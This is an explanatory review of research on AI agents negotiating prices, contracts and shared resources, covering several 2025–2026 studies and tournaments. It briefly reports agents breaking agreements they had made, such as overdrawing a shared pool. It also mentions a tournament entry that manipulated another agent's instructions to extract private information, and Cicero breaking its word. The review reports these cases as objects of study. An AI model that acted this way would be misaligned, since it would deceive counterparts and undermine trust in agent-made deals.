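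These agents shared a goal, so they had no reason to deceive each other. Their failures support the view that language models can break promises without meaning to, although there are many more ways to go wrong when writing code than when ordering stone.

### Whether people or stronger models would do better

Yao and colleagues did not test pairs of people, so their results do not show that people would divide the resources better. The nearest comparison comes from the photograph task, where people in an earlier study succeeded 86 to 91 per cent of the time, more often than the models, and needed only about 60 words per photograph between them. But these people spoke aloud, had no limit on turns and always had a matching photograph to find, although they chose from a larger set.

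None of the three models in the resource game was its developer's most capable, and all three now have successors. In games without conflict, 79.2 per cent of rounds were optimal between copies of Qwen 3.6 Plus, which the researchers tested separately, compared with 43.8 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Flash. *CoCoBench* (2026) tested cooperation on physical tasks in teams of two to four agents. The average success rate fell as teams grew, but the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable. Stronger models may therefore overdraw a shared pool less often, but cooperating on a physical task is different from bargaining over how to divide resources.

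### Remedies tried and remedies proposed

Giving both agents full information is the best-tested remedy in the resource game, where it raised efficiency by 5.7 percentage points. It has limited use in real negotiations, because a firm that reveals everything it needs may get a worse price. In 12 further games where the agents also knew each other's rewards, 64.6 per cent of rounds were optimal, but 12 games are too few to rely on.

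Yao and colleagues also tried two instructions with Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under strong conflict. Telling the agents to begin each round by describing their projects reduced overdraws from 28.7 to 17.5 per cent and raised optimal rounds from 20.7 to 28.8 per cent. Telling them to think about their partner's goals lowered optimal rounds to 16.3 per cent. The researchers suspect the second instruction distracted the agents from their own plans. Each test covered only 80 rounds, though, so the changes in optimal rounds could be due to chance.

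Other remedies remain proposals. Yao and colleagues suggest giving agents a lasting record of each partner, prompting them to keep negotiating after a mediocre result, and adding safeguards that hold them to their commitments. Khatua and colleagues likewise recommend making promises that a partner can check.

*AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested checks of this kind on teams of coding agents. The agents recorded what each piece of code would provide to the others, and software compared the finished code with the record and rejected any mismatch it could detect. If an agent revised an agreement, the software required every agent that depended on it to read the new version. Teams using this system passed 28.2 per cent more tests on average than teams that exchanged ordinary messages. The software also passed useful discoveries between agents, so the checks may not explain all of the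 improvement.

Du and colleagues compared written rules with enforced ones. Their system turns lessons from earlier problems into rules, such as requiring a review before an agent changes shared code. Without rules, new agents behaved correctly in 25.4 per cent of tests. This rose to 34.6 per cent when they could read the rules and 41.2 per cent when software also enforced them. Out of 47 tasks from CooperBench, pairs using the system completed 28 and a single agent completed 26. The difference is too small to show that two agents were better than one, but pairs without the system had done worse than the single agent.

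A similar safeguard in the resource game could record that Qwen had agreed to take 6 stone. If Qwen then ordered 10, the safeguard would send the order back and prompt Qwen to keep the agreement or renegotiate before either agent's order became final. This would have prevented both broken agreements described above. It would not have helped the agents that agreed on 5 stone each, because their problem was the agreement itself, which they kept.

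## Knowing what the other side wants and failing to use it

When GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash could see each other's projects, they overdrew the pool less often but became more likely to repeat a poor allocation. Understanding a counterpart therefore does not guarantee a good deal, because an agent must also work out which offers that knowledge makes possible and make them.

Logrolling, in which each side concedes on the issue it values less, requires a negotiator to know what the other side wants and to use that knowledge. Suppose delivery is worth 80 points to a buyer and price 20, and the reverse is true for the seller. Splitting the difference on both issues gives each side 50 points, whereas giving the buyer its preferred delivery terms and the seller its preferred price gives each 80.

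A buyer that knows the seller's priorities can also claim more for itself. It could ask for its preferred delivery and a price a quarter of the way from the seller's ideal to the buyer's. The buyer would get 85 and the seller 60, still more than the seller would get if they split both issues. Knowing the other side's priorities can thus help an agent increase the total or its own share, and it may manage one without the other.

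### A car with ten terms

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce tested whether language models could use knowledge of what the other side wants. They had two copies of a model negotiate the sale of a car. The copies had to agree on ten terms, including the price, delivery time, down payment, type of car, interior and warranty. Each copy had private weights for how much each term mattered to it, and these changed at random from one negotiation to the next. The researchers scored every contract for each side from 0, the worst contract that side could accept, to 1, its ideal.

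In some negotiations, an agent also received a list of its partner's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. Its prompt told it to demand something in return for whatever its partner badly needed, push hard on terms its partner cared little about, and never give anything away for free.

Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Both models write out their reasoning before they reply. Another language model searched this reasoning for beliefs about the partner. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the partner's five most important features and gave the right direction.

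By the middle of a negotiation, roughly 70 per cent or more of informed buyers' beliefs were correct. These buyers had the list in their prompts, so this mainly shows that they had read it and were thinking about it. Agents without a list also did better than chance, so they inferred something from the conversation. Before any offer, one informed buyer noted that the seller wanted a higher price, a sedan and annual service, which were the seller's top three priorities. It planned to push on the down payment and the trade-in allowance for its old car, because the seller cared little about them.

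### Information that helped the other side

The table shows the results with Qwen3-235B.

| Who had the partner's priorities | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both sides | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

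Giving the list only to the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seller's loss could be. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. Giving the list only to the buyer changed the buyer's score by less than 0.02 with either model.

Buyers scored higher than sellers in every row, partly because of how the scale works. A seller's ideal price was $55,000, but no buyer could pay more than $45,000, so sellers could get at most two thirds of the way from their lowest price to their ideal. Buyers could get up to four fifths of the way to theirs. The changes between rows are therefore more informative than the gap between buyers and sellers.

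The scores vary so little that these averages must leave out failed negotiations. If each failure counted as 0, Qwen buyers would average about 0.56 both when neither side had a list and when only the seller did. But the failure rates are uncertain. When Cosentino and colleagues reran the condition without lists for another test, 5 per cent of negotiations failed instead of 13.

The pair as a whole did benefit a little from information. In completed deals, the total score was about 5 per cent higher when both sides had lists than when neither did. But the agents failed to use the information for their own side. Cosentino and colleagues argue that a strategic agent would have left its partner barely better off than with no deal. That standard is demanding because the partner bargains too. Knowledge can even be a handicap, as it was for Schelling's informed parachutists, who did all the walking.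 Still, the sellers' offers show that they also missed gains they could have made.

### Concessions without a return

Cosentino and colleagues measured two things each time an agent revised its offer:

Concession = the sum of max(0, d × Δ) over the terms on which the agent has a belief about its partner

Own gain = the average of s × Δ over the agent's own top priorities

Here Δ is the change in a term since the agent's last offer, as a fraction of the term's range. d is the direction the agent thinks its partner wants the term to move, and s is the direction the agent itself wants, each either +1 or −1. Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and late delivery. It lowers the price by 0.1 because it believes the buyer wants a lower one, so its concession is 0.1. If it also delays delivery by 0.2, its own gain is (−0.1 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.05. If it changes only the price, its own gain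 is −0.05.

A negotiator who was logrolling would usually gain something for itself when it made a concession, but the agents' own gain was typically close to zero or negative. In negotiations where only one side had a list of the other's priorities, the informed side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Sellers moved their offers towards what they thought buyers wanted, so a list of the buyer's priorities gave them more ways to accommodate the buyer. DeepSeek buyers were accommodating too, while Qwen buyers held back what sellers wanted.

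This measure misses a concession that the partner reciprocates on its next turn. But the final contracts suggest that buyers rarely reciprocated sellers' concessions. When the two sides wanted different types of car, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the type of car or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price than sellers who got their way, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

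### The pull of the opening price

In an efficient contract, the price should depend on how much each side cares about it compared with the other terms. A buyer who cares mostly about a car's interior should accept a higher price for a better interior. In 123 negotiations over sedans, Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price had little to do with how much either side cared about price. It was much more closely related to the first price proposed, as if that offer had served as an anchor.

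They did not vary the opening price, so something else could have influenced both prices. Oh and colleagues did vary it, and their Gemini buyers paid more for a camera when the seller opened higher. This supports the anchoring explanation, but the negotiators had only one issue to settle, so the experiment does not show how much anchors interfere with logrolling.

The agents may also have relied on the opening price because they had little else to calculate with. The prompts that Cosentino and colleagues print give an agent its own priorities only as a ranked list, without numerical weights. The list showed that price mattered more than colour, but not how many thousand dollars a luxury interior was worth to the agent.

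### Stating a trade before every offer

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to make the agents logroll. Before each offer, both agents had to name something to concede, something to demand in return, and a package combining the two. The table gives the distance between the average contract and the nearest Pareto-optimal one, in the same units as the scores. A smaller distance is better.

| Condition | Distance, Qwen3-235B | No deal, Qwen3-235B | Distance, DeepSeek-R1 | No deal, DeepSeek-R1 |
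|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lists, no stated trades | 0.084 | 5% | 0.109 | 8% |
| No lists, stated trades | 0.095 | 5% | 0.120 | 7% |
| Lists for both, no stated trades | 0.053 | 13% | 0.074 | 11% |
| Lists for both, stated trades | 0.058 | 20% | 0.066 | 13% |

The lists brought contracts closer to Pareto-optimal, but stating trades made no clear difference. In one negotiation that suggests why, the buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller offered free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000, without accepting, rejecting or adjusting the buyer's package. Each proposal was a sensible exchange, but they moved the allowance in opposite directions and left the two agents no closer to agreement.

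The template prompted the agents for one reasonable exchange at a time. It included no instruction to compare several packages, respond to the partner's last one, or look for the terms the two sides valued most differently. Those steps lead from 50 each to 80 each in the example with delivery and price. Cosentino and colleagues suggest having agents search over sequences of offers, or training them on whole negotiations instead of single replies.

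### What a high deal rate conceals

A firm that judged its agent by how often it closed a deal would overlook most of these problems. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures them with TERMS-Bench, a test in which a language model bargains over a single price with a program that follows fixed rules. The program has a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. GPT-5.2 puts the program's moves into words but cannot change them. Because the researchers know the program's rules, they can calculate a near-ideal strategy against it.

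Thirteen models each played 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no zone of possible agreement. The table covers the other two thirds and includes a simple rule for comparison. Under this rule, each offer moves 30 per cent of the way from the previous offer to the reservation price, so a seller who asked for 100 and would accept as little as 60 next asks for 88.

| Negotiator | Deals reached | Average share of the surplus, counting failures as 0 |
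|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| 30 per cent rule | 99.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95 per cent of the possible deals. ByteDance's Doubao closed slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 but kept far less of the surplus.

The models also had trouble using what they learned about the program. Grok 4.20 formed the most accurate beliefs about its hidden characteristics but ranked only ninth on surplus. All 13 models did 1 to 6 percentage points worse when the program's messages honestly reflected its stance than when they were neutral. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them behave erratically.

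The researchers then gave some models the exact probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the program's hidden characteristics. This closed only 1 per cent of the gap to the near-ideal strategy for Claude Opus 4.7, and 18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Telling the models the program's true characteristics helped much more. Claude Opus 4.7 then did slightly better than the near-ideal strategy, which is only a calculated approximation, and Grok 4.20 roughly matched it. GPT-4o-mini hardly improved with either kind of information. These results are not fully conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues also mention another test in which leading models saw hidden information but closed only a limited part of the gap.

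The contrast with the car negotiations may exist because the two kinds of information take different amounts of work to use. A seller who learns that the buyer will pay up to 90 can ask for a price just below 90, but one who learns that the buyer cares about the warranty still has to decide what to ask for in return, and how much. A seller who learns a probability likewise has to weigh a better price against the risk of losing the sale.

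### Late deals and loss-making contracts

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares models with a different ideal, the equilibrium between two rational negotiators when one has private information. A manufacturer and a retailer negotiate how many units the retailer will buy and the total payment. Each unit costs 30 to make and sells for 60 in the shop. The retailer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the manufacturer considers both equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and each side's prompt states how much value that side loses with every round.

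A retailer who expects high demand may pretend to expect low demand to get better terms. In equilibrium, a manufacturer who moves first therefore makes an offer that suits a high-demand retailer. That retailer accepts, while a low-demand retailer refuses and makes a counteroffer. The models had all the rules and payoffs, but as manufacturers they opened with an average of 60.5 units, which is almost exactly halfway between 80 and 40 and wrong for either retailer.

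In 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model, 98.9 per cent ended in a deal, and the contracts captured 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus before any loss from delay. But deals took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Delay reduced the share of the surplus that the models kept to 66.2 per cent, compared with 96.4 per cent in equilibrium. The size of this loss depends on the discount factors that Liang and Xu chose. Real software can exchange offers in seconds, so an extra round may cost a firm very little.

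The models also made only partial use of the information they had about the other side's impatience. When the retailer was much less patient than the manufacturer, it got 40.2 per cent of the surplus, although its equilibrium share was about 13 per cent. When the manufacturer was the impatient one, the retailer got 70.9 per cent instead of 91. The people who bargained in Osaka had likewise offered more than selfish players would. Moving towards an equal split may be reasonable, since a counterpart who expects one may refuse anything less.

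Accepting a contract that is worse than no deal is a much clearer mistake. The prompts told the agents to refuse such contracts. The three most capable models always did, and the three in the middle accepted them in 0.6 per cent of their deals. Among the three weakest models, 19.2 per cent of deals lost money for one side. Most of these losing deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the experiment that do not reason at length before answering.

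In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, the retailer paid more than it could expect to earn. A low-demand retailer might order 40 units and assume that all of them will sell, for a total of 2,400. But demand varies around 40, so some units will probably go unsold on a slow day, and expected revenue is only about 2,160. A retailer that agrees to pay 2,300 thinks it will gain 100 but loses about 140 on average.

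The TERMS-Bench results fit this explanation. In that benchmark, GPT-4o-mini never offered or accepted a price worse than its stated reservation price. When Zhang and colleagues had the model work out its profit from resale values and costs, 32.6 per cent of its deals lost money. Liang and Xu recommend that firms using weaker models check the profit automatically before signing. They deliberately left such checks out of their experiment, so they did not measure how well they work.

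Liang and Xu paired the best models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with each other in 1,440 negotiations. Every negotiation ended in agreement, but the models' different bargaining habits changed how much each side gained. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max negotiated, the buyer got 79.0 per cent of the surplus if Qwen was selling and 61.2 per cent if Gemini was.

### Giving the buyer a formula

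Oh and colleagues tried to improve buyers by telling them what a good deal is worth. Their measure, MERIT, has three parts:

Score = 1.01 × saving + 0.88 × discount + 1.10 × match

- Saving = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)
- Discount = (asking price − price) / (asking price − seller's cost)
- Match = how similar the purchase is to the item the buyer wanted, with 1 for the item itself

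Suppose a buyer has a budget of $500 for a camera that cost the seller $400, and the seller asks for $550. The buyer scores 2.20 for buying it at $450, 1.72 at $480, and 1.40 at $500, but 0 for leaving without a camera.

Oh and colleagues fitted the weights to a survey of 180 people on Mechanical Turk, who read pairs of negotiations between language models and chose the better one from the buyer's point of view. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, MERIT scored 0.80 at predicting which negotiation people preferred, compared with 0.68 for profit alone.

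The main remedy, which the researchers call feedback, was a prompt that gave the buyer the formula, told it to maximise its score, and asked it to estimate the seller's cost as the conversation went on. The agents did not receive comments or scores on past negotiations. The table compares this prompt with one that only asked the buyer to reason before acting, and with a preset schedule of offers that rose steadily from half the budget to all of it. The seller was always DeepSeek-V3.2, and failed negotiations count as zero profit.

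| Buyer | Profit, ordinary prompt | Profit, formula | Profit, preset offers | Deals with preset offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $22.50 | $30.70 | $25.10 | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $14.40 | $24.10 | $6.30 | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6.10 | $19.60 | $40.60 | 67.1% |

The formula raised all three buyers' profits, and they still closed at least 99 per cent of their deals. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned twice as much with preset offers, even though a third of those negotiations failed. Across six buyers, the formula raised the average MERIT score from 1.58 to 1.75 with one product for sale, and from 1.54 to 1.79 with several.

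Oh and colleagues also trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on the negotiations that people preferred. Its score barely changed with one product, but with several it rose from 0.99 to 1.46, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 65.3 to 93.1 per cent. Putting the formula in the prompt raised the score almost as much, to 1.41.

### Why the formula may have worked

Unlike the ranked lists in the car negotiations, a formula lets an agent compare possible prices. One buyer reasoned that if the seller's cost was $400, a price of $450 would give the buyer a saving of 0.5 and a discount of 0.67. With the ordinary prompt, the same model had planned to pretend to be uninterested and see whether the seller would lower the price. The formula also rewards any purchase of the right item, which discourages a buyer from holding out too long.

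A prompt without the formula also helped. Oh and colleagues asked the buyer to estimate the seller's lowest price, judge how flexible the seller was, and consider how its next offer would affect the seller. With one product, this raised GPT-4o's score from 1.12 to 1.64, slightly more than the formula did. A similar instruction from Yao and colleagues, to think about the partner's goals, had seemed to make the division of shared resources worse. This may be because a buyer can base an offer directly on an estimate of the seller's lowest price, whereas an agent that knows its partner's goals still has to work out a good division. The experiments used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

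Much of the buyers' gain also came from the sellers. When nearly every negotiation already ends in a deal over the same product, a lower price only transfers surplus from seller to buyer. The increase in deals when gpt-oss-20b could choose among several products is better evidence that both sides benefited. Oh and colleagues did not test the formula on finding trades across many terms, the harder problem that the Salesforce agents failed to solve.

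The improved agents did not bargain with people either. The people surveyed only read finished negotiations and judged them from the buyer's side. Under the formula prompt, the buyer is supposed to assume the lowest realistic cost for the seller, and in one negotiation it began by guessing $300, although it thought this was probably too low. DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly always sold to buyers that reasoned this way, but a human seller who had paid $400 for the camera might be insulted by the resulting offers and leave.

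## Human negotiation advice tested in an AI tournament

People sometimes walk away from a profitable deal because the other side insulted them, so negotiation teachers advise their students to be friendly as well as firm. An AI agent has no obvious reason to take offence, and a firm might conclude that its own agent can safely be rude to one. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in a tournament between AI agents.

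The AI tournament took its format from Robert Axelrod, who ran tournaments around 1980 between strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that "nice" strategies did well. Axelrod's players could reward or punish each other in later rounds. But the AI agents treated every negotiation as their only one, so any benefit from friendliness had to come within a single conversation.

### A tournament of written instructions

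Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that the competition took place online in February 2025 and drew entrants from more than 40 countries. Each of the 278 entrants wrote a prompt instructing an agent how to negotiate. About three in ten reported considerable or extensive negotiating experience. Entrants could practise on the sale of a used lamp, but their prompts had to work in any role and in scenarios they had not seen.

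In a preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. Entrants then saw their results and revised their prompts. The final had 197 agents and three scenarios: the sale of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. In each scenario, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role. That made 38,612 negotiations per scenario and 180,098 in total across both rounds.

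All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. To make the prompts matter as much as possible, the researchers told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base its behaviour entirely on the entrant's advice. They also told every agent that it could walk away.

Vaccaro and colleagues examined four main outcomes:

- **Reaching a deal.**
- **Claiming value.** In the chair sale, each agent could trade with a furniture store instead, at a price it knew. If a seller could get $60 from the store and sold the chair for $85, it claimed $25. In the contract scenarios, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points from a deal and got 500 without one.
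- **Creating value.** This was the two agents' combined points, so it applied only to the contracts.
- **The counterpart's satisfaction.** The other agent answered a questionnaire about the outcome, the process, the relationship and how fair the negotiation had been.

The competition's ranking also rewarded agents that needed fewer messages.

### What warmth and dominance were worth

Vaccaro and colleagues defined warmth as being friendly and sociable and understanding the other side's needs without judgment. They defined dominance as being firm and pressing one's own interests, for instance by setting an anchor. A prompt could emphasise both. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised each quality. One of the researchers separately scored a fifth of the prompts, and the two sets of scores agreed well.

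The researchers then fitted this equation to the results:

outcome = a + b₁ × warmth + b₂ × dominance

Here b₁ is the average change in the outcome for each extra point of warmth, among prompts with the same dominance. The table multiplies the estimates by 50, the difference between scores of 30 and 80. "Unclear" marks an effect that could be due to chance.

| Outcome | Average | 50 points more warmth | 50 points more dominance | More warmth, deals only | More dominance, deals only |
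|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain, chair | $27.64 | +$3 | +$3 | Unclear | +$4 |
| Own points, employment | 1,634 | +112 | Unclear | −33 | +28 |
| Own points, rental | 1,900 | +226 | Unclear | −90 | Unclear |
| Combined points, employment | 3,267 | +338 | Unclear | Unclear | −7 |
| Combined points, rental | 3,807 | +522 | Unclear | Unclear | −17 |

Warm agents also reached more deals. For the chair, the estimates imply that 50 extra points of warmth raised the chance of a deal from 68 per cent to about 78 per cent, although the published figures are too rounded to calculate this precisely. Dominance had no clear effect on the chance of a deal.

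Most of warmth's other benefits followed from these extra deals. A completed rental contract was worth about 5,500 points to the two agents together, and an impasse was worth 1,000. Warmer prompts hardly changed the total value of a completed contract, so about 12 more deals in every 100 negotiations would account for the extra 522 points in the table.

The satisfaction scores followed the same pattern. In the contract negotiations, 50 extra points of warmth raised the counterpart's rating by roughly half a point, while the agents' average ratings ranged from about 3.5 to 5.2. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, the increase was less than 0.02 points. The scores for value creation and counterpart satisfaction therefore largely reflected whether the agents had reached a deal.

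In completed deals, warmth mainly moved surplus to the other side. In completed rental deals, a warm agent lost about 90 points and its counterpart gained almost as many. Across all rental negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, extra warmth gained the agent about 226 points and its counterpart about 325.

Dominance helped agents claim more in completed deals over the chair and the job, but did not clearly help in those over the rental or the table. Together, the two scores explained about 1 per cent or less of the variation in the final's results, so a firm could not use them to predict how a particular negotiation would go.

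### The ruthless agent, the therapist and the winner

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about the journal version of the study, describes an entry called The Art of the Deal. In the prompt, its author called for "ruthless tactics" and dismissed fairness as irrelevant. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it completed so few deals that it struggled even to claim value, which was all the author had asked it to do.

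Therapist 2.0 was prompted to see itself as a therapist rather than a negotiator and to put rapport first, but also to use what it learned by listening to extract as much value as possible. It did well on all four outcomes. Its success fits the advice to be both warm and firm, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no general benefit from combining them beyond what each contributed separately.

An agent that was warm without being firm could give away a strong position. Mr. Nice Guy's prompt scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance. In one negotiation, it offered to sell the chair for $100. The buyer replied that a similar chair cost $120 at a local store, and asked for a price closer to that. Mr. Nice Guy came down to $90, although its first offer was already below the store's price. The buyer mentioned the $120 again, asked for $80 and eventually got it. Neither agent seems to have noticed that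 the store's price was a reason for the buyer to pay more.

The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared before it made an offer. Its prompt used chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The agent first worked out its role and goals, then how much each issue mattered, which prices it could accept and when it should walk away. It also considered what the counterpart probably wanted and compared several strategies. The prompt included an instruction to keep all this reasoning hidden from the other side.

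NegoMate earned more points in the contract scenarios than any other agent. It also ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and second for counterpart satisfaction.

### Old advice and new tactics

Two pieces of advice for human negotiators, to be warm and to prepare, therefore seemed to also apply when AI agents negotiate with each other. Many entrants had expected ruthlessness to win, according to Walsh. After seeing their first results, the 157 people who entered both rounds made their prompts less warm and more dominant on average. Warmth was still associated with more deals in the harsher second round.

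The evidence for preparation comes mostly from one successful entry, NegoMate, whereas thousands of negotiations by many different agents support warmth. Vaccaro and colleagues did not systematically compare prompts with and without instructions to prepare. NegoMate may also have benefited from secrecy, since language models often reveal their reservation prices.

The advantage might also be smaller with newer models, because many of them reason at length by default, whereas GPT-4o-mini does so only when prompted. However, the car negotiations with ten terms showed that reasoning alone is not enough.

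People can prepare as NegoMate did, but not before each of nearly 400 negotiations in every scenario. One entry manipulated the other agent's instructions to make it disclose private information, a tactic with no real human equivalent. This made the entry among the best at claiming value but left it in the bottom 12 per cent for counterpart satisfaction.

### Whether warmth itself made the difference

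The results are correlations across prompts that different people wrote. Every agent met every other, so a warm agent could not have done well merely by drawing easy opponents. But warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways. Mr. Nice Guy's prompt, for example, also suggested offering the other side unrelated favours, such as building it a website for free.

Warm agents also asked more questions. The estimates imply that an agent 50 points warmer would ask about one more question in every five messages. These questions may have helped by revealing what the counterpart wanted. If so, a blunt agent that asked them might have done just as well. The agents that abandoned The Art of the Deal may also have left because of its terms rather than its manner.

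A direct test would change only the tone of a prompt. The closest evidence comes from Chinese-language simulations by Hua and colleagues, where breaches of social norms made deals less common. This suggests that rudeness can cause an impasse between language models, although those simulations used GPT-3.5, an even older model.

Rudeness might do this by misleading the other agent. Like the carpenter who heard an offer of 50, an agent that receives a contemptuous message may infer that no acceptable offer is coming, and leave even though the other side was prepared to concede. There was much room for such mistakes in the contract negotiations, where between 31 and 37 per cent ended in an impasse even though a deal would have given the pair at least four times as many points.

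Walsh also reports a caveat from Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may have to put up with bad treatment.

### The same model on both sides

GPT-4o-mini learned from human writing, including many conversations in which people thank each other or break off talks with bullies. Telling the model to forget what it learned about negotiation does not erase this training. Warmth may therefore have worked because the model imitated people's responses to it.

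If so, the finding depends on how developers train their models. An agent such as DORA, which learned without human examples, would have no reason to respond to a thank-you. A developer could also train a language model to ignore the other side's tone.

Imitation cannot fully explain how models bargain, however, because the models that Shah and colleagues tested, unlike people, hardly adjusted to the strength of their bargaining position. Advice for human negotiators about tone might therefore also work for AI agents, even if advice about using a strong position does not.

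GPT-4o-mini also fails to reach agreement unusually often, and it closed far fewer deals in TERMS-Bench than any other model. An agent that already closes nearly every deal cannot close many more, but being warm could still make it concede too much. For such an agent, the 226-point advantage of warmth in the rental scenario could become a loss of about 90. This is an extrapolation, because the models in TERMS-Bench negotiated with a program that could not take offence.

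Experiments with other models suggest that style may matter less elsewhere. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where agents traded books for the company's employees, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes an earlier experiment in which users' requests for a friendly or aggressive style barely mattered. In retail negotiations described in Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more than when the agents were equally capable. The MIT tournament could not compare the effects of style and ability, because all its agents ran on the same model.

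A larger comparison of models may help settle this. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), Yale University announced in December 2026 that researchers had run 15,000 negotiations among five leading models to find out which did best and why. The announcement did not name the models or the winner, so it is not evidence for or against warmth.

### What the tournament implies for people

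Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, some of whom are people. In MIT Sloan's press release, Vaccaro warns that different tactics work against AI agents and people. For example, she says AI agents are much easier to trick into revealing private information. The tournament did not show whether warmth works equally well on both.

To check whether an AI model's satisfaction ratings resemble people's, the researchers gave a model transcripts of negotiations involving people and asked it to answer the questionnaire as each person would. Its ratings correlated with the 228 real ones at 0.58. The model could partly predict how satisfied people had been, but this does not establish that people would accept more deals from a warm agent.

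Vaccaro and colleagues also began testing the agents against people. An early version of their paper reports that 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations, which would be about eight for each of the 197 agents. They estimated that a reliable ranking would need at least 100 per agent. A later version of the paper lists the absence of negotiations with people as a limitation.

People may also discount friendliness from a machine. Diplomacy players distrusted Cicero's messages, although Cicero broke its word less often than they did.

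## AI agents trading on behalf of employees

In the MIT tournament, every agent knew what each possible deal was worth. Outside an experiment, an agent has to learn this from its principal, and the two may misunderstand each other before any bargaining begins. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents running on the company's Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of its employees. A second experiment used books to measure how well such agents understood the people they represented.

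### A week of classified advertisements

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers shaped each agent's instructions. For example, one agent bargained like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck because the employee had asked it to.

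Everyone had $100 to spend. Afterwards they received a gift card for that amount, plus what they had earned from sales and minus what they had spent. The agents met on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where software gave them turns at random to advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. They negotiated in ordinary language and never asked their users for approval.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Employees could watch one market of each kind but did not know how the two differed or which one's deals would be carried out. After surveying them, Anthropic revealed that the real market was one of the two that used only Opus. Its agents had listed more than 500 items and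 struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

The participants' enthusiasm (46 per cent said they would pay for such a service) is weak evidence of what other people would think, because they had volunteered, worked for the company whose models they were testing, and traded with colleagues. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its better model gets better deals. The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the participants' opinions, because models were assigned at random in the mixed markets.

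### What a weaker agent cost

One employee was selling a folding bicycle that was about ten years old and needed repairs. A Haiku agent sold it for $38 in one of the four markets, and an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another.

Opus agents represented both sides in the $65 negotiation. The buyer's agent had advertised that it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent suggested about $75, and the buyer's agent pointed out problems with the tyres and latch and offered $55. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and the buyer's agent agreed. The seller's agent might have got more, since it could have read the buyer's limit in the advertisement.

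If both prices were within the zone of possible agreement, the $27 gap only changed how the buyer and seller divided the surplus. Other differences between the models affected whether people traded at all. The table shows Anthropic's estimates of what a person gained by having Opus instead of Haiku.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | Could it be due to chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Unlikely |
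| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | Possibly |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Unlikely |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Unlikely |

Two extra deals is a large difference, because the average person in the real market took part in between five and six. The price differences are also large compared with the median price of $12. If two Haiku agents would trade an item at $20, then on these estimates an Opus seller would get $22.68 for it from a Haiku buyer, and a Haiku seller would get $17.55 from an Opus buyer.

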